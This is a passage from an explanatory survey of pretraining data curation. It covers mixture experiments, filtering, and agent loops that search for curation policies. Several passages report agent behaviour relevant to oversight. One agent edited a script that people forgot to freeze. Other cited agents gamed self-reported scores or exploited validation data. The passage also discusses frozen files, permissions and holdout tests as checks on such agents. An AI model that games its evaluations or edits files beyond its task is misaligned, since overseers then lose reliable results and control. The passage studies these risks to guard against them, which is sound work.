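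Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show how large the error can be and how to correct it. If a run has T tokens and a scarce source of n tokens makes up a share h of them, the model makes T·h/n passes through that source. Shortening the run by a factor of S without shrinking the source divides the passes by S. The correction is to shrink the source by S too, which keeps the number of passes the same. In the example, the proxy would read only 200 million tokens of science, four times each.

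Zhou and colleagues tested this correction on a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of selected Wikipedia articles and web text. With 1/16 of the full run's tokens, a single uncorrected experiment's estimate of the best web share (from 0 to 1) was off by 0.85, and the corrected estimate was off by 0.10. Four uncorrected experiments of increasing length reduced the error to 0.014, but together they used 94% as many tokens as the full run. At 30 million parameters, the correction made the single small experiment's estimate worse. The small experiments were shorter than the full run but used the same model size, so the method corrects for only one cause of bad transfer, run length, and the effect of model size remains untested.

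The best share of scarce text falls as runs get longer. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the best share for a music corpus was 10% in runs under 30 billion tokens and 2% to 5% at 200 billion. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports that the best mixture at small scale can be used for much larger models, but it assumes unlimited fresh text from every source, which the best sources can't provide.

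It is less clear how many passes are too many. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which about four passes were as good as new text and further passes helped less. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which draws on more than 2,000 runs, found that scarce text can be used for up to 15 or 20 passes when it is mixed with plenty of other text, and that the best number depends on the amount of scarce text, the model size and the compute. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which studied code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, found that the best number barely depended on the amount of unique text and was higher for kinds of text that models predict well.

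If the second of these papers is right about unique text, a developer can choose a number of passes for each kind of data and calculate its share of the training run from that. At four passes, the science bucket would make up 8% of a 10-trillion-token run and 4% of a 20-trillion-token run. If the first paper is right, the developer has to run new experiments to find the number of passes whenever the bucket grows.

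Poolside's report cites research finding that the best mixture depends jointly on data size, mixing ratio, model size and compute. Its own evidence, from production training, covers only how often datasets are repeated. The hand-designed mixture for its larger model, M.1, repeated small, high-value datasets too often, as the team confirmed afterward in smaller experiments. For the next model, Poolside rephrased some of those datasets into new text to repeat them less.

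### When a rougher corpus wins

Strict filtering causes the same problem, because it turns a large source into a small one that the model must train on many times. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested an extreme case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter, DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of many sizes on each version until the loss stopped improving or they reached their compute limit.

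With little compute, the unfiltered sample did worse than all five filtered versions, but it beat them all with models of at least 330 million parameters trained long enough. Even documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order eventually helped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep junk separate from useful text, while a small one lacks the capacity.

This result applies only in the long run, which is very long for web-scale pools. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat RefinedWeb's filter, and about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, so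 it could easily be far off. They say filtering should still matter when compute is the bottleneck, and compute is currently the bottleneck.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that training repeatedly on too few unique tokens from DCLM could give worse results than training once on RefinedWeb's larger, lower-quality corpus. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that small "golden" subsets lack the diversity needed for training. Poolside now drops only the 25.8% of web samples it scores as noise, then ranks the rest and samples less from the lower buckets. This change recovered about 34% of the high-quality documents that its older rules had thrown out.

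To check whether a filter is too strict, a developer can start by counting how many passes the full training run would make over the filtered data. If it would make ten, the small proxy runs in which the filter looked good probably never repeated any data, so they did not measure the effect of repetition.

### Ordering data in stages

The evidence on how to order training data is much weaker than that on what share each source should have. Most teams train on a broad mixture first and move to a smaller, cleaner one during the "cooldown", the final part of training, when the learning rate (the size of each update) falls. The rationale is that the model retains more of the data it is trained on last.

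Marin's 8-billion-parameter model went through several such phases, including a second cooldown from 11.1 trillion to 12.75 trillion tokens. Marin says the phases "were not planned in advance" and depended on changing timelines and the data available. But the team ran short trial cooldowns to choose the data for the real one. Such trials have an advantage over proxies because they start from a saved copy of the large model itself. Poolside likewise notes that it can save one copy before the learning rate falls and reuse it to test several data mixes.

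These trials compare only different endings, so they don't show that a staged run beats a run of the same length with a fixed mixture. Marin trained the model once and changed the data and the learning rate together. Most research on mixtures doesn't test this either. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* holds the mixture fixed throughout training and leaves changing weights to future work, and Mohri and colleagues didn't order their data. Small proxy runs may not help much here, since a tiny model that reads 3 billion tokens has no stage of training equivalent to the eleven-trillionth token of a large run.

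There is better evidence on the narrower question of when to introduce specialist data. In the music experiments of *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, mixing a suitable share of the specialist text into pretraining beat saving all of it for fine-tuning, at every compute budget. So a developer with a small, valuable dataset should probably include some of it in pretraining.

Mistakes in the data also matter more in late stages of training. During the cooldown of its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin found questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, in a cached bundle of data. It also found that its shuffling method was not mixing documents properly. The team started a new cooldown with a different shuffle and cleaner math data. A stray benchmark file that would hardly matter among 20 trillion tokens makes up a much larger share of a small final mixture, so that mixture needs to be decontaminated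 again. A jump on a single benchmark soon after a change of stage is a reason to check for contamination.

### What people still choose

People decide which datasets enter the pool. Datakit accepts a dataset only if its license is broadly permissive or explicitly allows model training, and downloads it from its original publisher. Stack v3, a collection of code, regularly removes files whose owners opt out, so later downloads contain slightly less and nobody can rebuild Marin's corpus exactly. Held accepts this to leave creators in control of their data. Hall credits Held personally with finding most of the source data, running the mixture experiments and building the evaluations.

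People also choose the buckets, and a regression can't distinguish two documents in the same one. If a topic called "health" contains both medical papers and supplement ads of similar measured quality, their shares of the mixture rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues found that the best way to run the proxies depends on the bucketing. When the buckets were web topics, it helped to leave some topics out of some runs, which can reveal that a topic is worthless. When the buckets were sources that people had already picked for quality, including every source in every run worked better.

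The benchmarks and their weights matter most. In the invented example, counting programming twice nearly doubled the share of code, from 17% to the 32% cap, with no change in the data. Poolside's search favored coding because Poolside builds coding models. The mixture it found for its smaller model includes 30.6% raw code, 25.4% synthetic text and text about code, and 25.2% ordinary web pages. Poolside calls the losses on commonsense questions unsurprising given the objectives it chose.

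## Letting an agent run the search for a curation policy

Marin's regression can only adjust the weights of buckets that people have defined. An agent can write the rule that decides which documents get in, test it with a training run, and rewrite it. Three groups published detailed records of agents doing this in 2026, and all three used some version of the same loop:

1. Inspect. The agent reads the task description, a sample of the pool and the notes from earlier attempts.
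2. Propose. It writes a curation policy as code.
3. Build. The code runs on the pool and produces a training set of a fixed size.
4. Train. A program that the agent can't change trains a model on that set.
5. Score. The same program tests the model and returns the results.
6. Record. The loop saves the code, the results and the manifest, which is the exact list of documents the run used.
7. Revise. The agent changes the policy or replaces it, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out.

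Meng and colleagues write the goal of their version, AutoData, as a formula:

f* = argmax over f of J( A( f(D, X, B) ) )

D is the pool of documents, X is a table of their features, such as length, and B is the number of documents to select. The policy f picks B documents, A trains a model on them with fixed settings, and J scores the model. The agent searches for the f with the highest score, and people choose everything else, so this is degree 4. Since f is a program and not a list of weights, the agent can't fit a curve to the scores of past policies to predict the score of a new one, so it has to guess, test and read the results.

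### Searching a corpus that was already clean

AutoData drew its documents from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token English corpus that NVIDIA had already built from Common Crawl by clustering documents, scoring them with reference models and reweighting the clusters. Each policy had to select 14.4 million of ClimbMix's 553 million documents, or 2.6%. The agent could use each document's length, share of word sequences that don't repeat, topic and format label, and perplexity, which measures how badly a small Qwen model predicts the text.

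To test a policy, Meng and colleagues drew 880,000 documents from its selection and trained a 125-million-parameter model on them for about ten minutes on one H100. They did this four times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. Each search had 200 such steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each ran one search to lower bits per byte on held-out ClimbMix text and another to raise the average score on 22 tasks. That average is on the same scale that Yu and colleagues used for ReScraper.

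They then compared the best recipe from each kind of search with a random sample and three human-designed methods, at five model sizes and with three training runs each. The table shows some of the results.

| Selection method | Bits per byte, 125M | Bits per byte, 897M | Bits per byte, 1.3B | Task score, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.9484 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 | 0.261 |
| DCLM's classifier, adapted | 0.9954 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 | 0.247 |
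| Middle band of perplexity | 0.9605 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 | 0.254 |
| Regression over 24 topics | 0.9550 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 | 0.257 |
| Agent, searching on bits per byte | 0.9475 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 | 0.265 |
| Agent, searching on task score | 0.9529 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 | 0.273 |

Models trained on data chosen by the three human-designed methods predicted held-out text worse than models trained on a random sample at every size. This comparison favors random sampling because the held-out text also came from ClimbMix, so it has the same mix of pages as a random sample, and a filter that favors some pages changes that mix. The task score doesn't have this bias. On that score, the human-designed methods trailed random sampling by 2% to 5% at 1.3 billion parameters, a small gap for such a noisy measure. These methods were made for dirtier data, and ClimbMix probably had little left for them to remove.

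The agent did better than the human methods but barely better than random sampling. Its best advantage was 0.19% in bits per byte, at 537 million parameters, and at 1.3 billion both of its recipes were slightly worse than random. The advantage at 897 million parameters is worth about 3% of training compute, judging by how fast the random-sample models improved with size. Reflection would have counted that as noise. The measured gains in task score were larger but not statistically significant. At 1.3 billion parameters, for example, the better recipe scored 0.273, with a standard deviation of 0.013 between training runs, against 0.261 for the random sample.

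Richer features didn't help measurably either. On a smaller pool, Gemini 3 Flash counted each document's factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid steps. GPT-5.5's best recipe from these counts reached 0.95021 bits per byte, compared with 0.95037 from perplexity alone and 0.95048 from all the features together. Random samples varied with a standard deviation of 0.00077, so the differences between these three results are too small to rank them. Meng and colleagues read the result from the counts as a sign that such annotations are worth pursuing, but a developer would be paying for annotations whose benefit the experiment couldn't detect.

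### One recipe, line by line

GPT-5.5 wrote the recipe with the lowest bits per byte at step 93, and its remaining 107 attempts produced nothing better. The recipe works like this:

1. Draw 4.8 million documents, a third of the budget, uniformly at random and keep all of them. This protects the breadth of the corpus.
2. For each of the remaining 9.6 million places, draw three candidates at random.
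3. Give each candidate a diversity score from its share of non-repeated word sequences. The code compares the share with the average and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so that one freak page can't dominate.
4. Give it a predictability score in the same way, with higher scores for text that the Qwen model finds easier.
5. Give it penalties between 0 and −1 for unusual length and for an unusual number of characters per token, in either direction.
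6. Add these up as diversity + predictability × (diversity + 1) / 2 + the two penalties.
7. Subtract up to half of the average score of the candidate's topic and format, and more for common combinations than for rare ones. Otherwise a genre that scores well as a group would crowd out the rest.
8. Add a random number to each score and keep the highest of the three candidates.

Boilerplate is very predictable, so a plain sum of the scores would reward it. Step 6 avoids this by giving predictability little weight when diversity is low. Suppose a clear explanation scores 0.6 for diversity and 0.5 for predictability, an ordinary page scores 0 for both, and a page of repeated legal notices scores −0.8 and 0.9. With a penalty of −0.3 for each page, a plain sum gives 0.8, −0.3 and −0.2, so the notices beat the ordinary page. The recipe's formula gives 0.7, −0.3 and −1.0, which puts the notices last.

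The random numbers in step 8 come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each candidate's chance of winning proportional to exp(score). DataRater uses the same formula to weight texts within a batch. Without the topic adjustment, the explanation in the example wins about 65% of the time, the ordinary page 24% and the legal notices 12%.

The recipe selects very lightly. The pool is large enough to compare 57 candidates for each place, but the recipe compares only three, leaves many of those choices to chance, and excludes about 94% of the documents from any comparison. Gemini's best recipe is even less selective, since it fills 85% of the budget with a plain random sample. In a pool this clean, the search seems to have led mostly to recipes that do little selection.

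The recipes also differed by model. GPT-5.5 used contests between a few candidates in 91% of its recipes. Claude and Gemini each used quotas, for example by topic or length, in 87.5% of theirs. Gemini used the topic labels in only two of 200 recipes, while GPT-5.5 used them in 178. A developer who searches with one model will therefore see only some of the possible policies, and could widen the search cheaply by adding a second model.

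Each search took 200 steps × 4 seeds × 10 minutes, or about 133 GPU-hours, which is 33 hours on four GPUs. All six searches took 800 GPU-hours, or $1,600 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, excluding the agents' tokens and the compute for the features. Reading 400 billion tokens with the Qwen model to get the perplexities probably took several hundred GPU-hours, more than a search, though a developer would need to do it only once.

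### Choosing 10,000 examples out of 665,000

Curation-Bench, the test bed in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, started from a pool with more room for improvement. Its main task is fine-tuning, not pretraining. The agent selects 10,000 of 665,000 question-and-answer examples, most of them about images. A fixed program then trains a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on the selected examples and averages the model's scores on eight benchmarks. The agent has ten attempts per session.

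The model scored 28.8 before fine-tuning and 37.1 after training on the full pool. With data selected by Claude Code, an agent running Opus 4.7, it scored 33.7 on average over three sessions, which is 59% of the full gain with 1.5% of the data. A random sample needed 100,000 examples to do as well. Two published selection methods reached 33.2 and 33.3 with 10,000 examples, and a third, which used about as much compute as ten of the agent's attempts, reached 33.6. The agents could also run the loop reliably, with fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 attempts, not counting crashes caused by outside problems.

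A session's result is its best score out of ten attempts, so some of it is luck. The fair comparison is with the best of ten random samples, which scored 32.5, rather than the random average of 31.9, and this reduces the agent's advantage from 1.8 points to 1.2. On two other models and one other pool, the advantage over random selection was only 0.4 points.

Most of the agents' work was local tuning. In one typical session, Claude's first policy balanced the sources and scored 33.1. Eight of the nine later attempts adjusted the number of examples per source or added a batch of text-only examples, and the best of them scored 33.7. Another agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, used three of its ten attempts in one session mainly to change random seeds. This is a poor use of a training run, since the seed alone can change the score a lot. When Claude repeated one policy with a different seed, its score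 fell from 33.1 to 32.3, a drop equal to two-thirds of the agents' advantage over the best random sample.

The researchers labeled every attempt by whether it tried a new kind of policy and whether it was shallow, meaning a reactive adjustment with little reason behind it. Without special instructions, 27% of Claude's attempts tried a new kind of policy and 47% were shallow. These percentages are rough because Claude Opus 4.7 also assigned the labels, but the published logs show the same pattern. Small edits are a sensible choice for an agent with ten attempts, since they keep what already works and usually take less effort to write.

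The researchers then changed the instructions. Listing possible strategies raised the share of new policies to 43% but left the best score at 34.0. Giving the agent optional summaries of research papers didn't raise the best score either. The agent mentioned the richer ideas in its plans, then mostly went back to adjusting quotas. Requiring a written observation and hypothesis before each attempt made the agent's notes much better grounded but lowered the average score to 32.9.

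The search changed when every attempt had to adapt a specific method from a specific paper, and attempts had to rotate between kinds of method. The share of new policies rose to 67%, and shallow attempts disappeared. In the best session, Claude's first five attempts adapted published methods, and all five scored below a random sample. On the sixth attempt, it selected the examples that the untrained model predicted worst, which raised the score to 33.7. On the ninth, it also removed the most extreme 5%, which are often garbled, and reached 34.9. Two published methods scored 34.1 and 34.5 with ten times as much data.

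The average over sessions supports a weaker claim. Three sessions with the rule averaged 34.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, while sessions without it averaged 33.7. The rule seems to make finding a much better policy more likely, but it doesn't reliably improve a session. The worst of the three scored 32.6, and an unlucky developer who stopped after five attempts would have concluded that the papers were useless.

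In a further test, the agent could also use another model to rewrite the examples it selected. With a 9-billion-parameter rewriter, it reached 34.7 after 20 attempts, compared with 32.6 for a fixed rewriting template.

Curation-Bench also includes one pretraining task, though not for a language model. The agent filtered captioned images from the web, and the program used them to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, from scratch. Training on all of the roughly 8.8 million available pairs gave an average accuracy of 0.134 over 38 tasks. The best human-designed filter gave 0.147 and the agent's gave 0.166. This is a much bigger improvement than AutoData's, probably in good part because raw web captions include a lot of junk, while ClimbMix had already been through a careful pipeline.

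### Nineteen training runs of 38 hours

In the largest experiment, Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face (*Autoresearch for Data*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of 11,000 H100-hours to find the best data mixture for a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. The pool was FineVision, a dataset of 24.2 million examples that five researchers had spent months building from 185 sources. The agent could filter examples, set each source's share, divide training into stages, repeat data, import outside datasets and have another model write new questions and answers about images.

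Each training run took 38 hours on eight GPUs, so the agent didn't run continuously. A timer checked the jobs every 30 minutes and started a new agent session when a job finished or failed. Each session had no memory of earlier ones and relied on a file of instructions, a logbook of ideas and a structured record of results. Over 64 sessions, the agent trained 19 models.

The best run raised the average over ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. The baseline was all of FineVision shuffled together, which the team calls the strongest mixture it had found in more than 200,000 H100-hours of earlier work. *A real run, a narrow result* (2026), an unsigned and apparently machine-written critique on a co-author's page, points out that all 19 of the agent's mixtures beat this baseline, and that nobody gave a human researcher the same budget for comparison. The 19 wins are very unlikely to be luck, but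 they also suggest that the baseline was easy to beat, so the result is little evidence of how the agent compares with a person who tunes mixtures.

The agent was good at finding faults. The grader for one benchmark of school science questions accepted "B" as an answer but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. The agent spent three days trying to fix the low scores by changing the training data, for example by ending training on sources with short answers. Then it read the grading code, found the flaw, and found similar flaws in two other benchmarks. After the team regraded every run, the best run, experiment 5, went from 4.6 points below the baseline on the science questions (64.6% against 69.2%) to 1.6 points above it (77.6% against 76.0%).

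Experiment 5 had a short-answer ending too, which the agent designed in response to a broken grader. The improvement remained after regrading, so the ending may have helped for other reasons. An automated search will respond to a bug in the evaluation as it would to a real weakness in the model, and here each misdirected attempt used 304 GPU-hours.

The team deliberately let the agent decide how to combine the benchmark scores. It first averaged 19 numbers, which gave extra weight to benchmarks that report several. It then switched to 11 numbers, averaged over the last few thousand training steps, and changed that range of steps four times. Averaging over steps was reasonable, because the agent found that the science score varied between checkpoints (saved copies of the model) about five times as much as the number of questions could explain. But the agent kept revising the rule after seeing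 the results, and the winner depended on the rule. Experiment 11 was best by the agent's final rule, and experiment 5 was best by the team's simple average.

The agent never used large-scale annotation, the tool the team had expected to matter most. It calculated that eight GPUs could annotate about 57,000 images a day, or 0.6% of a training list of 9.7 million examples, too few to change the score measurably. Drugov and colleagues call this short-sighted and suggest that 2 million new examples might have helped. At the measured 12 seconds per image, those would have taken about 6,700 GPU-hours, or 60% of the whole budget, so the agent's caution is understandable. Because the agent never tried it, the experiment doesn't show whether generated data would have helped.

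The agent also edited a program that the team had not protected. In several sessions, it had asked a person to change the annotation script to read local datasets. In a later session, it noticed that the script wasn't on the list of frozen files and wrote that the script "was ours the whole time." It added the feature with nine tests and checked that the frozen files were unchanged. The rules allowed this, and the edit was harmless, but it shows that an agent will find out which files it can write to, and that during the search it can change any file people forget to protect.

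### What each test costs

The three experiments cover a wide range of prices. The table uses H100-hours, and the dollar figures again assume $2 per hour.

| Experiment | GPU-hours per test | Tests | GPU-hours for 1,000 tests | Cost of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoData | 0.67 | 200 per search | 667 | $1,300 |
| Curation-Bench, CLIP pretraining | about 4 | 10 per session | 4,000 | $8,000 |
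| Hugging Face | 304 | 19 in all | 304,000 | $608,000 |

Hugging Face considers it normal for an agent to need hundreds of tests to find something original. Its agent could use four machines at once, so 1,000 tests would take 13 months. Fifty machines would take about a month, but the team doubts that an agent could keep track of 50 lines of research, because its own agent often changed its interpretation of the results.

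AutoData used tiny models to make its 200 attempts, and its advantage had disappeared by 1.3 billion parameters. The Hugging Face agent tested at its target model size, which limited it to 19 attempts. A sensible compromise is to search with tests that need little compute, retrain the best few policies at two or three larger sizes, as Meng and colleagues did, and reserve compute for the larger runs from the start. Longer searches can still help when each test needs little compute, since average scores in Curation-Bench kept rising from 10 attempts to 50.

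### What to freeze

An agent with access to a command line can change much more than data, so the first job is to fix everything else. Hugging Face's list of frozen files had 39 entries. These experiments support freezing:

- The model, the training code, the number of steps and the software versions. Hugging Face computed a fingerprint of all frozen files before every launch, and any difference stopped the loop until a person had looked.
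- The code that removes duplicates and benchmark questions, because a change there silently changes which data exists.
- The manifest of each run. Hugging Face's trainer checked the fingerprint and row count of the list before the first step, so a run could not use data different from what the agent had submitted.
- The random seeds. An agent that can set them will sooner or later tune them.
- The scoring rule, including the weight of each benchmark and the checkpoints to average. People should write it down before the first run.

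A frozen grader can still be wrong. The agent should be able to read it and report faults, and a person should correct them and regrade every run, as the Hugging Face team did.

File permissions are not enough here. The Hugging Face agent ran under the same account that owned the files, so it could have restored its own write access, and the team describes the permissions only as an early warning. Running the agent under a separate account would give stronger protection. Listing the files the agent may edit and locking the rest is also safer, because any file left off the list stays locked.

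### What to hold out

Reusing one test for every decision is risky because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If K equally good candidates have scores that vary with standard deviation σ, the highest will exceed the average by up to about σ√(2 ln K). For 200 candidates, that is at most 3.3σ. The effect is smaller for real candidates because they share the same test questions, so their errors are correlated. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, found that choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.27 points at the largest budget, compared with the 1.30 points the formula predicts. The inflation grew with the budget.

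The problem is worse in other settings. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites tests on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, in which agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entry by true test score. It attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the winner.

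The cleanest remedy is a final test on benchmarks the search doesn't use. *CURATEEVO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for post-training data. An agent rewrote the curation code after reading failures on a development set, and the loop undid any revision that didn't improve the objective. The evolved code beat earlier methods by about 3 points on average on three benchmarks kept out of the search. Curation-Bench and the Hugging Face experiment had no such test and picked their winners on the benchmarks that had guided the agent.

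An agent that can read a benchmark's questions can tailor the data to them even if it never sees the scores. Hugging Face's agent read all 2,114 questions in one part of a benchmark and found that 84% tested the recognition of people, places, artworks and text. It then cut general questions about images from 22% of the mixture to 12%. A researcher might do the same, but the change fits the data to that benchmark and may be worthless elsewhere. Removing benchmark images from the pool doesn't prevent this. Reading the questions also let the agent find the grading flaw, so it is probably best to give the agent full access to a development set and none to the final test set.

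The final test should also be a different kind of test from the one used in the search. AutoData's held-out text came from the corpus it was selecting from, and searching against such text favors selections that resemble the corpus. A few benchmarks on other skills and a larger model would have been harder tests. Contamination checks also need strict limits. Curation-Bench blocks a submission only when exact matches with a benchmark reach 10% or near-copies reach 20%, and below those levels it gives at most a warning.

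Developers can also limit how much the agent learns from each score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On eight datasets, agents with this yes-or-no answer did as well as agents that saw the full score, or better. The restriction also allows a guarantee. If N is the number of possible sequences of answers up to a given improvement, n the number of validation questions and δ the accepted chance of being wrong, the validation accuracy is within

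ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

of the true accuracy. With 5,000 questions, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, ε is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. That is too loose to confirm a gain of one point, and halving it takes four times as many questions. Yes-or-no answers would also have kept the Hugging Face agent from noticing that one benchmark was behaving oddly.

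### Signs that a loop is fitting its test

Ordinary reuse of a validation set seems to do less harm than theory allows, and the agents of Bertran and colleagues overfitted little by default. When the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A developer can watch for several signs of this:

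- The gap between the search score and a hidden score widens. *FML-bench* (2026) subtracts the improvement on the test set from the improvement on the validation set and treats a positive difference as overfitting. This needs a hidden set that a person or a separate program scores during the search.
- The gain shrinks when someone measures it again. The Hugging Face gain of 4.0 points at one checkpoint falls to 3.3 when averaged over the last three. Most of it survives, but a gain of half a point might not.
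- The total rises while an important part falls. In experiment 5 the combined score on one benchmark rose slightly, while its section on reasoning fell from 330 to 299 out of 800. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls it an inversion when the total favors a candidate that damages something important, and more runs won't fix it, because the total isn't merely noisy. The loop has to report every part separately.
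- An idea works in only one recipe. *One baseline. Nineteen branches*, a map of the Hugging Face runs, shows that quality filtering and short-answer endings helped in one line of recipes and failed in another. The last run kept nearly the same ingredients in a different order, and its score moved a lot. Either the effects depend heavily on the rest of the recipe or they are partly noise.
- The agent keeps changing how it measures success. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that the gap between the chosen entry and the best one grows with the number of validation methods in use, more than with the number of entries. It is an untested hypothesis, and the same work's trial of hidden validation sets was too small to settle whether they help.
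- The notes justify data choices by the format of the test, such as the length of its answers, and no longer mention what the model can't do.

Bertran and colleagues also offer a direct check. They compress the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens and give it to a fresh agent that has the training data but no validation set. If the new agent can't match the result, the original probably depended on chance features of the validation set. The check caught every checkpoint where agents had exploited the validation data and wrongly flagged 9% of those where they hadn't. A curation policy like GPT-5.5's would need a longer prompt, but its main idea fits in a sentence: keep a third at random, and fill the rest with the likely best of three, scored on varied and readable text. A second agent could rebuild the policy from that sentence, and its score would show how much of the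 advantage came from the idea rather than from details tuned over 200 rounds of feedback.

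## Having a model find or create its own source material

The agents in the published searches chose mostly from pools that people had collected, although Drugov and colleagues also let their agents import outside datasets. A curator can get past the limits of a given pool by finding more sources, writing new text from the sources it has, or generating data without a source.

### Finding sources

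Web crawlers know of far more addresses than they can fetch, so they have to choose which to fetch first. Common Crawl prioritizes sites by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. In simulations, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* found that choosing sites by centrality did little better than choosing at random, and worse than random according to some quality classifiers. A few sample pages from a site were a better guide to how deeply to crawl it, because about half of the variation in quality scores is between sites.

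Suppose a crawler can fetch 1,000 pages from ten large sites. On one site 60% of the pages are good, and on the other nine 5% are. Fetching 100 pages from each site gives about 105 good pages. Fetching ten from each as a sample and the remaining 900 from the best site gives about 550. These numbers are invented, but the simulations also showed a severalfold gain in good pages per fetch.

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, ranked pages by their estimated influence on pretraining. They tested this on a graph of 900 million pages from a commercial search engine's index. After fetching only 21% of the addresses, they trained models that did as well as models trained on earlier crawls.

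A language model plays a larger part in *Data Scout* (2026), which collects text on a single subject. The model writes a taxonomy of the subject, which supplies the starting topics. The crawler then probes each subdomain and crawls further only where it finds relevant pages. The resulting text was 70 times as relevant as a general web sample in mathematics and 82 times as relevant in astronomy. But relevance only measures whether a page is on topic, and a page about astronomy can still teach a model very little.

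Both studies found much of the missing material on sites that Common Crawl already lists but doesn't crawl deeply enough, so getting it depends more on a classifier and a sensible crawl budget than on a model that explores the web. *Host-Aware Web Crawling* estimates that each crawl leaves tens of millions of known, high-quality pages unfetched. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per page, 50 million pages come to 50 billion tokens, or 0.25% of a 20-trillion-token corpus. That would barely change the corpus's size, but it could matter a lot for a scarce subject.

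Crawling by predicted quality also makes mistakes harder to find. A developer can check a filter by reading some of the pages it discarded, but has no pages to read from a site the crawler never visited. A taxonomy written by a model has a similar weakness, since a topic the model leaves out gets no starting points. Reserving some fetches for randomly chosen sites would give the developer a sample to compare against.

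Little is public about agents that choose sources more freely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ALAS, a system that plans a curriculum for a subject, retrieves current web pages and turns them into questions and answers. ALAS then fine-tunes its own model on these questions and answers, tests it and revises the curriculum. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a small pipeline picks source datasets by web search, starting from three human-written queries. Neither system builds a pretraining corpus.

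People at AI developers still seem to do most of this work. Reflection got Beam's web pages from outside providers and a selected part of Common Crawl, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It also used licensed textbooks and bought some post-training tasks from vendors, and found these tasks good but expensive. There seems to be no public account of an agent choosing the sources for a large pretraining run or negotiating a license. An agent could probably do much of the work of finding sources and reading license terms, but a person has to sign the contract and take responsibility for it.

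Reflection's method can add valuable data that arrives during a training run by keeping the part of the training list that the model has already trained on and rebuilding only the rest.

### Writing tasks that separate a weak model from a strong one

Rewriting a page changes its form, while a model can also use the page to create a task that nobody had written. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, built such a system at Meta. It has almost the same name as the AutoData of Meng and colleagues but does a different job. It works on one document at a time:

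1. A "challenger" model reads the document and writes a question, a reference answer and a grading rubric.
2. A weak model and a strong model each try the question several times.
3. A judge model scores their answers and checks the question itself.
4. The main agent accepts the question if the strong model does well and the weak one doesn't. Otherwise it tells the challenger what went wrong and asks for another.

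The weak model has little to learn from a question that both models answer correctly, and if both fail, the question may be flawed. For questions about computer science papers, the strong model (397 billion parameters) had to average at least 65% and the weak model (4 billion) less than 50%, with a gap of at least 20 points.

The table compares this loop with a single pass of ordinary prompting, in computer science and in law.

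| Average score | Computer science, one pass | Computer science, loop | Law, one pass | Law, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Strong model | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In computer science, the challenger's early questions were usually requests for broad summaries that the weak model could handle. Later ones were about particular steps or results. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of failures were because the question was too easy.

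The legal questions had the opposite problem of being too hard. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing if every attempt scores zero. Kulikov and colleagues dropped the fixed thresholds and had the judge decide whether each question suited this kind of training. The accepted questions were easier, and the weak model's scores on them varied more.

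They then trained the weak model on both kinds of data. On an outside legal benchmark, it scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on the one-pass questions, and 0.441 after training on the loop's questions. The untrained strong model, about 100 times as large, scored 0.404. GPT-5 graded the benchmark answers, so the scores did not depend on the judgment of Kimi-K2.6, which had written the training questions and supplied the training reward. Part of the gain may come from format, since the loop also shortened the questions from about 1,600 characters to 900, closer to the length of the benchmark's questions.

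A third experiment, on mathematics and physics, produced a smaller gain. The score on an outside benchmark rose from 50.4% to 51.5% with the loop's data and to 51.1% with the one-pass data. In 55% of the validation-set answers that went from wrong to right, the original model had run out of its 65,536-token limit and the trained one had finished, so the improvement came as much from shorter reasoning as from better reasoning.

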